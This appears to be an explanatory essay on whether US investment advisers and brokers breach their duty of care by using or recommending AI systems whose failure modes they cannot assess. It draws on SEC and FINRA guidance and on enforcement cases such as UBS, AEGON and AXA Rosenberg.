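# Fiduciary duty and AI systems that advisers cannot evaluate

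## What a fiduciary owes, and how AI enters the relationship

A fiduciary is a person or firm legally bound to act for someone else's benefit in certain matters. Examples include trustees, company directors, solicitors and, in the United States, investment advisers, the firms that people pay for advice about securities. US investment advisers owe their clients a duty of care, which requires them to be competent, informed and diligent, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own or anyone else's interests ahead of the client's. Under financial law, the duty of care means that an adviser who does not understand an investment has no sound basis for recommending it. Advisers now also work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they did not build and may be unable to assess, some of which can place trades without a person confirming them. It is unsettled how far the same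 reasoning applies to these systems.

### What makes a relationship fiduciary

Judges have never agreed on a single definition of a fiduciary. The UK Supreme Court recently tried to work one out from first principles in *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (2025), a case about car loans. The court began with the trustee, who holds property for a beneficiary and may not use it for private ends, and asked what other relationships have in common with that one. It relied heavily on a 1984 Australian judgment by Justice Mason. On Mason's account, a fiduciary undertakes to act for another person and has discretion to make choices that affect that person's interests. The other person depends on how the fiduciary uses this discretion and is vulnerable to its abuse. The undertaking can be implicit. Courts look at what someone in the fiduciary's position should have understood, so a firm can become a fiduciary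 without having thought about it.

A factory supervisor named Johnson bought a £6,499 Suzuki on credit arranged by the dealer, which told him in writing that it would find the product that "best meets your individual requirements". The lender paid the dealer £1,650.95 for the introduction. Johnson and other buyers argued that dealers who choose a loan for a customer owe that customer a fiduciary's loyalty. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because any onlooker would have seen a seller pursuing a profitable sale, though Johnson still recovered the commission under consumer credit legislation. Counsel for the lenders had compared the dealer to a waiter who calls a wine the perfect accompaniment to the meal. The diner may rely on that advice, but everyone understands that the waiter still works for the restaurant. One party's trust is therefore not enough to make the other a fiduciary, which is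 an obstacle for anyone who wants to treat an AI company as one merely because people rely on its product.

Federal law makes US investment advisers fiduciaries, so they do not face this case-by-case inquiry. Their federal duty includes care as well as loyalty, whereas English judges reserve "fiduciary duty" for loyalty and the obligations that go with it. *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the federal duty, is the main official statement of it.

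An adviser can breach the duty of care without breaching the duty of loyalty, and vice versa. Larry Grossman, a principal of an advisory firm, recommended offshore private funds to clients, and the SEC cites his case as an example of an adviser failing to reasonably investigate securities first. This would have breached the duty of care even if Grossman had gained nothing from the advice. For the duty of loyalty, the SEC cites its 2017 action against Strategic Capital Management and Michael Breton. By the agency's account, the adviser placed trades through a master account and waited to see how they turned out. It then assigned the profitable trades to itself and the losing ones to clients, which would have breached the duty of loyalty however skillfully it picked the trades.

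### Where the federal duty comes from

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 (the Advisers Act) was the last in a series of laws that Congress passed in response to the stock market crash of 1929. Section 206 makes it unlawful for an adviser to use any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" a client, or to engage in a practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. The Advisers Act does not define a fiduciary duty, but the U.S. Supreme Court derived a fiduciary standard from that language in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963).

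Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960, the firm bought shares shortly before recommending them for long-term investment. The price rose within days of each report, and the firm sold at a profit without telling subscribers any of this. The SEC asked for an injunction to make the firm disclose the practice. The lower courts refused because the SEC had shown neither an intent to injure subscribers nor any actual loss. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Congress had recognized advisers as fiduciaries, and that courts had long required fiduciaries to show "utmost good faith, and full and fair disclosure of all material facts" and to take reasonable care to avoid misleading their clients. The Court also rejected the firm's defense that it had honestly believed in its advice.

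*Capital Gains* is an imperfect foundation for an argument about AI, though. It concerned a hidden conflict of interest, and the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that the SEC wanted only disclosure, a mild remedy compared with damages. An adviser who has no conflict of interest but relies on a poorly understood model has done something quite different from what the Bureau did. The 2019 interpretation is a fuller source for the claim that the Act also requires competence and diligence. Most commenters on the draft accepted that a duty of care exists, but the law firm Dechert questioned whether enough authority supported it. The SEC kept the duty in the final text and pointed to enforcement cases such as Grossman's. The federal duty of care is therefore established in practice, but it has less Supreme Court support than the duty of loyalty.

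To prove a violation of section 206(1), the SEC must show scienter, roughly an intent to deceive, but simple negligence is enough under section 206(2). If a firm sincerely trusted an AI system and never checked where it goes wrong, the SEC would be unlikely to pursue it under section 206(1) but could plausibly do so under section 206(2).

The scope of the duty depends on what the adviser has agreed to do. An adviser who manages a retail client's portfolio for a continuing fee has to keep monitoring it, while one who sells a single financial plan for a one-time fee usually does not. The adviser and client can shape their relationship by agreement, after full disclosure, but the client cannot waive the duty altogether. The 2019 interpretation applies to robo-advisers, the online services that give investment advice by algorithm, just as it does to advisers who meet clients in person.

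Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, come under a separate rule, *Regulation best interest*, in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations). When a broker-dealer recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer, it must act in that customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made". To do so, it must disclose the material facts, exercise reasonable care, manage conflicts of interest, and maintain policies to achieve compliance. Unlike an adviser's duty, the rule applies only when the broker-dealer makes a recommendation, and only if the customer is an individual investing for personal or household purposes.

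The two regimes are more alike in the care they require. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations covers both brokers and advisers and applies an objective test to both, based on the circumstances when the firm gave the advice. For a firm that uses AI, the choice of regime therefore probably affects when the duty starts and stops more than how careful the firm must be while it lasts.

### Three ways AI reaches a client

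A firm that uses an AI system, recommends one, or connects a client to one can be called an "AI intermediary," but the client's position differs a good deal among the three cases.

An adviser may rely on AI to produce its own advice. *Investment Advisers’ Fiduciary Duties*, a 2020 law-firm memorandum by Caiazza, Rosenblum and Sartain, describes robo-advisers that track clients' account activity and use it to shape their advice, which reduces the need for questionnaires. A retiree might trade heavily for a month because she is merging old accounts, and the model could mistake this for an appetite for risk and move her savings into shares. She deals only with the adviser and may not know that a model was involved. According to the memorandum, the adviser is responsible for every decision its program makes.

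**Recommending.** The adviser tells the client to hand part of her savings to another company's automated manager. The SEC's 2019 interpretation extends the fiduciary duty to all investment advice, including advice about engaging a sub-adviser, a second adviser who takes on part of the work. An AI service that manages money under that kind of arrangement fits that description well. Suggesting a general-purpose chatbot for household budgeting is harder to classify, because it may not be investment advice.

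**Connecting.** A client instructs an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, to keep 60 percent of her portfolio in shares. Her broker lets the agent send orders straight to her account, and no person confirms them. The broker has not advised her to do this and may have made no recommendation, in which case the best-interest rule would not apply to the broker.

Advisory firms today use AI mostly for internal work. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade body, and two compliance firms surveyed 411 advisory firms in April and May 2026 (*Survey*, 2026). Eighty percent had formally adopted AI tools, but only 37 percent had policies and procedures for testing and validating the tools' output. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) breaks down the adopters by use: 70 percent of firms restrict AI to internal work such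 as drafting messages or summarizing research, and 10 percent allow client-facing or other external uses.

If both of the survey's percentages refer to all 411 firms, more than half of the adopters have no written procedure for checking outputs. Some firms surely check without one, and 72 percent said they had increased their compliance testing around AI. Others may have a written procedure that nobody follows. The organizers sent the questionnaire to their own members, clients and contacts, who probably take compliance more seriously than the average firm.

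### Explaining a model and knowing when it fails

People can mean two different things when they say that an adviser "does not understand" an AI system, and confusing the two leads to mistakes in the legal argument.

An adviser may not know how an AI system computes its output. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of numerical weights learned in training, and people usually cannot tell from those weights why a particular client got a particular recommendation. An adviser may also not know when the system fails, including for which clients, in which markets, how often and how badly. A failure mode here means a particular way of going wrong, together with the conditions that cause it.

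A firm may be able to explain how a tool works without knowing whether its recommendations are good, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one adviser uses a network whose reasoning nobody at the firm can explain. The firm has tested it on several thousand old client files, found that it gives poor allocations to people with irregular incomes, and now sends those clients to a human planner. A second adviser uses a ten-line formula that every employee can explain. It harms retired clients by telling them to hold far too much in shares, but nobody at the firm has checked what it recommends for them.

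An adviser who does not know the conditions under which a system fails can directly harm clients, because even with good intentions the adviser cannot steer them away from those conditions or know when to decline the system. Being unable to explain the system's computation does not do comparable damage by itself. An advisory firm cannot trace what happens in the brain of its best stock analyst either, but it relies on her because it knows her record and the limits of her expertise.

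Caiazza and colleagues' advice to firms fits this division fairly well. They doubt that highly technical detail about how an AI system reaches its decisions would help clients. But they want firms to test a system before deploying it and periodically afterwards to check that its performance stays within expected bounds. They also want firms to consider telling clients what might lead the firm to override the system. A firm can hardly write that disclosure without some idea of when the system goes wrong.

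I would not push the distinction too far, and nor should a court.

The distinction has limits because tests reveal failures only under the conditions that someone thought to test. Under other conditions, an adviser may have no warning without some understanding of how the system works. Loyalty raises a separate problem. The *Columbia Law Review* note *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* argues that robo-advisers can meet the duty of care and that regulators should worry more about conflicts of interest, because a firm can program an algorithm to favor its own products. An outsider may well need to know how the algorithm produces its recommendations to detect this bias. The note's argument about care is more convincing for software that follows rules its programmers wrote than for systems that form their own rules from data, including connections that people cannot see.

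A firm may use an AI system, recommend it, or connect a client to it without being able to establish under what conditions the system fails or how badly. Does the firm lack the reasonable basis that the duty of care requires, even if the results so far have been good? If the firm could have found out with ordinary effort and did not try, the case looks like familiar negligence. The case is harder if the firm did everything it could and still could not find out, because the only careful course left may have been not to go ahead.

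## The duty to understand what one recommends

Courts and regulators decided that ignorance can make a recommendation improper long before advisers had AI systems to worry about. They worked the rule out for securities, and the reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. An adviser's advice must serve the client's best interest.
2. The adviser must believe that it does, and must have a reasonable basis for that belief.
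3. Nobody has a reasonable basis for recommending an investment without understanding its risks, rewards and costs.
4. An adviser who lacks that understanding must therefore acquire it or refrain from making the recommendation.

In 1969, an appeals court held that stock salesmen must have a reasonable basis for their recommendations, and the SEC set out a similar requirement for advisers in 2019. Most of the detail about what "understanding" involves comes from guidance with little or no binding force. Anyone who wants to extend the argument to AI would have to rely mainly on that detail.

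### Why a recommendation needs a basis

Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser must serve the client's best interest at all times and must also have "a reasonable belief" that its advice does so. The second requirement holds advisers to something they control, since nobody can know on the day of the advice how an investment will turn out. A rule based only on results would make advisers liable for bad luck and excuse anyone who guessed right.

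The requirement to have grounds for a recommendation goes back at least to *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the SEC's punishment of five salesmen. In 1962 and 1963 they had sold shares in U.S. Sonics, a small electronics company with a promising ceramic filter for radio circuits. Sonics had run at a loss since its founding and was insolvent when they sold the stock. The salesmen knew that its finances were weak but still told customers that the price would double, and one said that Sonics would make Xerox "look like a standstill." Part of their information came from an anonymous 14-page report with no financial statements. Sonics went bankrupt in December 1963. The SEC barred four of the men from the industry and the fifth for 60 days. They appealed, arguing that they had at most made good-faith predictions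 about a speculative stock.

The court upheld every sanction. It held that a salesman needs "an adequate and reasonable basis" for a recommendation. The court explained that lacking one amounts to deceit because a dealer who recommends a security implies, just by being a dealer, that the advice rests on a reasonable investigation. If nobody has investigated, that implied statement is false however the stock performs. Securities lawyers call this the shingle theory, after the sign that a professional hangs outside the office. The court also held that a salesman may not rely blindly on the company that issued the security, and that small, recently founded companies call for more checking than others.

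*Hanly* is somewhat weaker support than its wording suggests, because these men hid bad news they already had, so the court did not need to decide what happens to a salesman who hides nothing and simply doesn't know. A later appeals decision, *Hiller v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, comes closer to that question. Hiller argued that the basic issue was whether his firm had reasonable grounds to believe that its statements to customers were untrue or misleading. The court replied that this misconceived a dealer's responsibility, since a dealer implicitly claims to have an adequate basis for an opinion. Having no reason to doubt a product is therefore not enough to justify recommending it. A firm makes the same argument as Hiller when it defends an AI tool by pointing out that nobody has reported a problem with it.

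The SEC says an adviser must investigate an investment thoroughly enough to avoid basing its advice on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information." Relevant matters include liquidity, volatility, the cost of selling, and likely performance in a variety of market conditions. The SEC generally expects heightened scrutiny of high-risk products such as penny stocks. It singles out leveraged exchange-traded products, which aim to multiply an index's return and are designed mainly for short-term trading. Even if one suits a retail client at the start, the adviser would have to monitor it daily.

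An adviser has to study the product and also judge it in the context of the client's portfolio and objectives. The same kind of derivative can protect a cautious client against a change in interest rates or, held on its own, expose her to a risk she did not want.

### What counts as understanding

An adviser could read every available page about a product and still not understand it. US brokerage firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit regulator that the SEC oversees. According to FINRA's 2012 guidance, *Heightened Supervision of Complex Products*, a broker's reasonable diligence must result in an understanding of the product's potential risks and rewards. A broker who recommends a product without that understanding could violate FINRA's suitability rule. FINRA described its revised rule, also from 2012, as codifying obligations previously found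 largely in case law.

If diligence has to produce understanding, then a firm that did everything it could to assess an AI system, but still could not find out when the system fails, has not done enough. The SEC's wording for advisers suggests the same, because it calls for a "sufficient" investigation. But both regulators were writing about products that a competent person could understand with enough work, so neither had to consider products that nobody can understand.

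FINRA also distinguished knowing a product's payoff from understanding its risks. With a "worst-of" note, for example, the amount the investor gets back depends on whichever of several indexes does worst. Suppose that a note tied to three indexes loses principal if any one of them falls by 30 percent, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. If the three always fall together, the investor has a 10 percent chance of a loss. If they move independently, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A broker who knows the repayment formula could still underestimate the chance of a loss by a factor of nearly three. FINRA therefore expects brokers to know about any relationship between the underlying assets and how the product might behave in both normal and extreme markets.

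The same FINRA guidance lists questions for firms to answer before anyone recommends a complex product to a retail investor. Several would apply almost unchanged to an AI-managed account. Who should the firm not offer it to? What assumptions underlie it, and how sound are they? Under what scenarios would the promised benefits fail to appear? Could something less complex achieve the same objective? FINRA also wants firms to check after approval that the product still performs as they are selling it.

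Ten years later, FINRA's *Complex Products and Options* (2022) stated that, under the newer best-interest rule, a broker could breach the duty of care by "not fully understanding" a recommended investment, even if it could have been in the best interest of some customers. In May 2026, FINRA (2026) announced a review of how firms supervise worst-of notes that do not protect the investor's principal. In a letter to firms, it asked, among other things, what training staff must have before they can sell the notes, according to the National Law Review.

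The clearest statement covering both advisers and brokers is in the SEC staff's April 2023 bulletin on care obligations. The staff answer "Yes" to the question of whether a professional needs to understand an investment before recommending it. They explain that without that understanding, the professional cannot have a reasonable basis for believing that the advice fits the client. Their list of things to consider includes potential losses, unusual features and the investment's role in the client's portfolio.

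In the bulletin's section on complex products, the staff ask for heightened scrutiny because complexity may make a product harder for firms to understand, but they do not prohibit advisers from recommending one. They suggest that firms have qualified and experienced people vet such products, train the professionals who recommend them, and write down the reasons for a recommendation. Firms should also consider whether a simpler, cheaper or less risky alternative would serve the same purpose. A firm with a duty to monitor the account should consider procedures for re-evaluating the product while the client holds it.

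Many large firms keep a list of approved investments. According to the staff, the firm and the individual professional both have a duty to understand what they recommend, so even after the firm has reviewed an investment, the professional remains responsible for "personally understanding" it and cannot rely solely on colleagues' work. If the same rule applied to an AI-managed portfolio, the people who recommend it to clients could not rely solely on the firm's technical team to understand it.

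### The UBS options strategy

The SEC's *In the Matter of UBS Financial Services Inc* (2022) applies nearly the whole argument to one set of facts. Between February 2016 and February 2017, UBS sold a program called the Yield Enhancement Strategy, or YES, to about 600 advisory clients, who committed about $2 billion. Clients pledged their existing securities as collateral, which a specialist team in New York used to trade options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

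The team sold options that would cost the client money if the index moved a long way in either direction, and bought other options to limit the loss. This kind of trade brings in a small income in calm markets and occasionally loses a lot. In an invented example, the index stands at 2,000. The team sells one option that pays the buyer if the index falls below 1,900 and buys another that pays the client if it falls below 1,800. It does the same for rises above 2,100 and 2,200, and collects 5 points overall. If the index finishes between 1,900 and 2,100, the client keeps the 5 points. If it finishes at 1,800 or lower, the client owes 100 points and loses 95 after counting the income, which is as much as the trade earns in nineteen good periods.

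The YES team toured UBS offices and pitched the program to the firm's financial advisers. The team generally told them that YES had historically gained about 3 to 5 percent a year, with a worst-case annual loss of about 1 percent. It acknowledged that YES had lost up to 11 percent in a single month, but presented this as an opportunity to sell options at higher prices afterwards. It sometimes compared the program to writing hurricane insurance.

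YES had no registration statement or other formal offering document, so advisers and clients depended on what UBS gave them. This included an email noting that the strategy's "worst year was down 1.02%," a 17-page slide deck with standard warnings, and the usual account-opening papers. UBS also calculated the downside risk on each account every day, but did not share its internal risk reports with advisers or clients. Those reports generally put the potential maximum loss between 10 and 20 percent, and one chart from September 2016 showed that a 12 percent fall in the market would produce a loss of about 18 percent.

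The written materials warned that selling options was risky, and some advisers had understood from the YES team that losses could be significant. But the SEC found that certain advisers did not understand how serious the downside was, or that YES could lose money when markets became volatile, which was its main failure mode. Before UBS opened the program to new clients, an internal email of November 2015 listed training as a condition of approval, but the training that advisers received was inadequate. YES lost 13 percent in December 2018 and 18 percent over that year, and many advisers were as surprised as their clients.

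The SEC concluded that some advisers had been "unable to form a reasonable belief" that their advice was in their clients' best interest. It found that UBS had violated section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, which requires only negligence. It also found that UBS had violated section 206(4) and the rule under it that requires advisers to have written compliance policies. UBS settled without admitting or denying the findings.

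The settlement came to $24.6 million, which the SEC (2022) rounded to $25 million in its announcement. Of this, $7.2 million was profit and interest, which the SEC treated as already paid because UBS had compensated investors in related arbitrations. The other $17.4 million was a penalty that UBS had to distribute to harmed clients. According to the SEC's *Order Authorizing the Transfer to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2026), the clients received 358 payments, which fully compensated them for their losses.

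The SEC's order excluded one group of YES clients from the compensation fund. UBS had hired the YES team from another bank, Credit Suisse, along with a number of financial advisers who brought about 300 YES accounts with them. These advisers and their clients generally understood the downside, and most if not all stayed in the program. The same team ran the same strategy for the excluded clients and the compensated ones, so the SEC evidently objected to advisers recommending YES without understanding it. The timing supports this reading, because the advice at issue dates from 2016 and early 2017, and YES accounts did not begin losing money until early 2018. On the SEC's account, the advisers lacked a reasonable basis for their advice even while the returns looked fine.

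The SEC might never have brought the case if YES had kept making money. UBS had the missing numbers in its own files and could easily have passed them on. The order is therefore more useful for AI cases in which a firm's technical staff know which clients a tool serves badly but never tell the advisers using it. It is less useful when the firm cannot get such numbers from anyone.

The SEC staff also cite a 2021 settlement with Frontier Wealth Management and the adviser Shawn Sokolosky. Sokolosky made unsuitable recommendations, partly because he "did not adequately understand" a fund's trading strategy, underlying investments and risks.

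### Good intentions without expertise

US pension law compares a fiduciary with someone who knows the subject, so an adviser who did his honest best with a difficult product may still fall short. The law is well developed on this point because many of the people who oversee pension plans are company managers or union officials with no background in investment. Fidelity's *What do I need to do if I am a fiduciary?*, a guide for employers, quotes the standard in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which covers private-sector plans. It requires the care that a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters" would use.

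In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), the trustees of an employee share-ownership plan had bought the employer's stock based on an old appraisal, without properly checking whether its assumptions still held. The appeals court found a breach. *A Prudent Process Protects Fiduciaries*, by the law firm Verrill, quotes the opinion's best-known line, "a pure heart and an empty head are not enough," and describes the resulting test as a "prudent expert" standard. A year later, in *Katsaros v. Cody*, another appeals court held that pension trustees' unfamiliarity with investments was no excuse. An advisory group reporting to the Department of Labor (2002) adapted the *Donovan* line, writing that good fiduciaries need "a pure heart and an educated head."

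Fiduciaries who lack the necessary knowledge must get competent help before going ahead. The ERISA cases apply to an ordinary adviser's retail accounts only by analogy, because ERISA does not govern those accounts. The analogy is a good one because the adviser, unlike many pension trustees, is selling expertise.

The comparison with an informed person is easy to apply when informed people can evaluate the product, but much less clear for an AI system whose failures nobody can assess. The statutory test is how a prudent expert would act, and such a person might well decide against putting someone's pension into a system that experts cannot evaluate. That would weaken the argument that the fiduciary did no worse than an expert would have done. The pension cases do not settle the question, because the trustees in them could have found out more.

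The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA's fiduciary rules, tried to go beyond the ordinary standard for cryptocurrency. In March 2022 it warned fiduciaries to exercise "extreme care" before adding cryptocurrency to the investment menu of a 401(k), a common type of workplace retirement account. Its reasons included the volatility of these assets, the difficulty of valuing them, and the trouble ordinary savers would have making informed decisions about them. The department withdrew the warning in May 2025, pointing out that ERISA contains no "extreme care" standard and saying that it neither endorsed nor disapproved of cryptocurrency in these plans.

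The withdrawal removed a special level of caution that had no basis in the text of the statute, but fiduciaries still had to investigate cryptocurrency as a knowledgeable person would. A regulator who told advisers to use "extreme care" with AI would face the same objection. The ordinary duty to understand avoids it because that duty already applies to unfamiliar products without a new rule.

### Disclosing ignorance instead of curing it

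Under the last step of the argument, an adviser must either learn or abstain. *Hanly* seems to allow a third option. The Second Circuit wrote that a salesman who lacks essential information about a security "should disclose this," along with the resulting risks. An adviser might therefore hope to recommend an AI-managed account while telling the client that nobody at the firm knows when it goes wrong.

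The passage does not go that far. It comes just after the court's statement that a recommendation needs an adequate basis, so the more natural reading is that disclosure is an additional duty. A salesman might have good grounds for recommending a company but lack, say, its latest quarterly figures, and he should tell the customer that. Disclosure would not justify a recommendation that had no adequate grounds.

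In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC stated that disclosure and informed consent "do not themselves satisfy" an adviser's duty to act in the client's best interest. Similarly, a broker that discloses that it offers only a limited range of products must still meet the care requirement for each recommendation.

The staff's position on missing client information also supports abstaining. If a professional makes reasonable efforts but cannot learn enough about a client's finances, the staff think the professional should generally decline to give the advice until the information is available. They also accept that a firm may consider everything it offers and find nothing suitable, in which case it should recommend none of it. If knowing too little about the client can require an adviser to abstain, it would be odd if an equally serious gap in the adviser's knowledge of the product could not.

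However, a cautious adviser who refuses to look at anything unfamiliar may leave his client in a worse or more expensive product. The staff partly guard against this by expecting professionals to compare reasonably available alternatives, though they do not expect a professional at a firm with a very wide range of products to evaluate every one. An adviser can therefore properly pass over an AI-managed account he cannot assess, as long as he has considered enough other options to have a reasonable basis for his recommendation.

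### How much authority the argument has

A firm contesting the argument would probably start with the bulletin, whose first footnote says it has "no legal force or effect" and creates no new obligations. The UBS order is a settlement, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning, and UBS agreed to the findings only for proceedings involving the SEC. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity. The order is good evidence of what the SEC will pursue, but it does not bind a judge as precedent.

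The 2019 interpretation carries more weight because the Commission itself issued it, but it is still an agency's reading of a statute. Since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to such readings merely because the statute is ambiguous. *Hanly* is an appellate precedent, but it concerned brokers and arose under different antifraud provisions. The Second Circuit also noted that courts might apply the implied promise of an adequate basis less rigidly when an investor sues for damages.

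The requirement to understand a product has its strongest legal basis for brokers, because it appears in a binding regulation. According to FINRA, the best-interest rule requires a broker to use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand an investment's potential risks, rewards and costs. No rule spells this out for advisers, and the SEC declined to write one in 2019 because it preferred to keep the fiduciary duty flexible. The requirement therefore has to be inferred from an adviser's duty to investigate. That inference seems sound, since an investigation hardly seems adequate if the adviser finishes it without knowing how the client might lose money.

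Regulators have never required an adviser to foresee everything about an investment. The SEC staff ask for a "sufficient understanding" of risks, rewards and costs, and say that what is reasonable will vary with the circumstances. A firm could also object, citing FINRA's phrase "not fully understanding", that the duty demands too much because nobody understands any investment completely. But FINRA accepts that every product may perform differently than anticipated. It went further in 2022, when it observed that some risks of options strategies become apparent only after significant experience with them.

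They do expect the adviser to know roughly who should not own the product, what conditions would make it lose money, and how large the loss could be. The UBS advisers could have learned most of what they were missing from a single page of the firm's internal risk reports, without knowing how to price an option. By the same standard, an adviser would have to know an AI system's important failure modes well enough to decide which clients should avoid it.

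The measure fits an adviser who recommends an AI-managed account with little adjustment. It may not apply to a broker that only connects a customer's AI agent, because the best-interest rule applies only when the broker makes a recommendation. Brokerage rules sometimes impose duties even without a recommendation. FINRA notes that a broker must approve a customer's account before the customer can trade options, even if she makes all her own decisions. But the broker is assessing whether options trading is appropriate for the customer, and the approval would not show whether the broker understands her AI agent.

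When an adviser uses AI to prepare advice, the client is not buying the model, so the rules about understanding a recommended product do not literally cover it. The SEC's ban on basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information fits better. An adviser who has no idea how often a model misjudges clients' tolerance for risk has done little to establish that the model's information is accurate.

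## When an adviser's own model fails

Many investment managers rely on quantitative models, which are sets of formulas that turn market data into decisions about what to buy and sell. Their clients pay for the management and do not buy the model itself, and most advisory firms use AI under the same arrangement today. Between 2011 and 2025, the SEC settled three large cases against managers whose models had serious faults. Those models were simpler than current AI systems, but the cases are the best evidence of what the SEC punishes when a firm relies on a model it has not properly checked.

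The SEC can accuse an adviser whose AI model fails of misleading its clients, lacking adequate written procedures, or managing their money carelessly. An adviser that never told clients about the model has made few claims about it that could be false, so the SEC would have to rely mainly on the other two accusations.

### Advertising a model that nobody had checked

In 2010, AEGON USA Investment Management (AEGON), part of a Dutch insurance group, asked an analyst to build models for running investment funds. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018), the analyst had recently earned an MBA but had no experience managing portfolios and no formal training in financial modeling. AEGON gave him no meaningful guidance or oversight, and it did not confirm that the models worked before using them to manage clients' money. Three affiliated Transamerica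 companies managed, marketed or sold the resulting products, and investors put billions of dollars into them.

The companies advertised the absence of human judgment as an advantage. They called the process "emotionless" and "model-driven" in their marketing, and the analyst said on a podcast in 2012 that the model handled the weekly allocations and that he could not override it.

In the fall of 2011, AEGON's internal auditors had reported that the company had no formal controls to ensure that its models "function as expected," and that modeling errors might therefore go undetected. Two senior managers estimated that they could fix the problem by the end of March 2012. AEGON did not adopt a written validation policy until July 2013, although its parent company already required subsidiaries to test models before managing money with them. When a risk employee learned that AEGON planned to launch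 the Tactical Income Fund before anyone had validated its model, he wrote to senior management that the company was putting "the cart before the horse." AEGON launched the fund on schedule, and within three days a limited review by colleagues found that the model's allocations did not add up to 100 percent.

AEGON corrected the errors from that review but did not look for others until the summer of 2013. In the meantime, it launched two more funds that used versions of the same model. The full validation then found "numerous errors in logic, methodology, and basic math." The number of errors across all the models eventually passed 50. In some places the analyst had entered a percentage as a plain number, such as 1.77 for 1.77 percent, which made the figure a hundred times too large.

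In September 2013, AEGON stopped using the Tactical Income Fund's model without telling the fund's board or its investors. Two of the Transamerica companies found out by early March 2014 and did not tell investors either. That month, the funds' prospectuses stated for the first time that the funds "may" use a quantitative model.

The four companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018) breaks the $97.6 million total into about $53.3 million in disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains), $8 million in interest and a $36.3 million penalty. The settlement also covered misconduct that had little to do with validating models, including fund dividends that partly returned investors' own capital to them, so the total is a poor guide to what an unchecked model alone would cost a firm.

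Most of the violations concerned misleading statements. The SEC reasoned that the advertising "necessarily implied that the models worked as intended," and that two of the Transamerica companies had no reasonable basis for such claims. That implied claim closely resembles the implied promise of an investigation in *Hanly*. On this reasoning, a firm that advertises a model without checking it misleads investors from the first day, even if the model later proves sound.

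The SEC also found that AEGON and two of its affiliates lacked adequate written compliance policies. It made no separate finding about care. Its finding under section 206(2) of the Advisers Act covers all the conduct together, so nobody can tell from the order whether running an unvalidated model would have violated that section if the companies had been candid about it.

One of the companies, Transamerica Financial Advisors, was in much the same position as a firm that uses another company's AI tool. It offered client accounts that followed models built by AEGON, and it did not learn of the errors until August 2014. But its employees had worried about the analyst from the start. "We take the hit if he screws it up," they wrote in May 2011, before the firm had selected AEGON. The SEC found the firm negligent because it passed on AEGON's marketing without verifying that the models worked or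 telling clients about the risk its staff had recognized.

The SEC also penalized two AEGON executives, including Bradley Beman, the chief investment officer, who paid $65,000. *SEC Action Brings Lessons For Quantitative Fund Managers* (Daly and Maleva-Otto, 2018) quotes the SEC's finding that Beman knew the models might not work and did too little to have the firm confirm their accuracy. Daly and Maleva-Otto, both lawyers, group the corporate violations into disclosure failures and missing procedures. They add that under the Advisers Act "poor choices are not necessarily actionable," though a failure to disclose them may be. That reading has gained interest since July 2025, when Brian Daly became director of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers.

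### An error that went unnoticed for two years

AEGON's managers had an audit report. AXA Rosenberg did not know about its error for the first two years, but the SEC still faulted its conduct during that period.

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, and an optimizer weighed those risks against expected returns to choose a portfolio. In April 2007, the group's research center introduced a new version of the risk component. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers made a mistake in the code that linked this component to the optimizer. Some risks were expressed as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert them to the same scale.

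In a hypothetical example, a share's own risk is 20 percent and its risk from belonging to the oil industry is 10 percent. If the optimizer receives these as 20 and 0.10, it treats the industry risk as 1/200 of the share's own risk instead of half. The portfolio can then fill up with oil companies without the model flagging a problem. AXA Rosenberg's clients did complain that their portfolios held too much in certain industries.

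An employee discovered the mistake in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once. Barr Rosenberg, the group's chairman and the model's original programmer, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and leave the correction until the next version. Staff corrected the code between September and November, but the group did not tell clients until April 2010, after SEC examiners had arrived at its offices. In the meantime, it blamed the poor performance partly on market volatility. An outside consultant estimated the losses at $216.8 million across 608 client portfolios. The group repaid this amount and paid a $25 million penalty. The SEC barred Rosenberg from the industry and fined him $2.5 million (*In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg*, 2011). It found that he had violated section 206(1), which requires intent, as well as section 206(2). The SEC (2012) later called these its first enforcement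 actions over errors in a quantitative model.

The SEC found that two group companies had breached their fiduciary duty by "concealing and delaying to fix the error," which they could do only once somebody knew about it. The SEC did not find that the programmers' mistake was itself a breach.

For the period before June 2009, the SEC relied largely on its compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7. The rule requires advisers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Advisers Act, and an adviser can break it without breaking any other rule. The research center had told clients that its model assessed industry risks but had no reasonable procedures to ensure that it did so. It had tested the new risk component and run simulations before the launch, but these did not reveal the error. It had no independent check of the programmers' code. The SEC concluded that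 because of these gaps the error "operated undetected for more than two years."

This finding is more useful for AI cases than the cover-up is, because it means that a firm can break the law by failing to look for a defect it does not know about, and that having run some tests is not a complete defense. The law firm Cadwalader (2011) similarly wrote that the order strongly suggested that advisers who manage money with quantitative models must have written procedures for identifying and reducing the models' risks.

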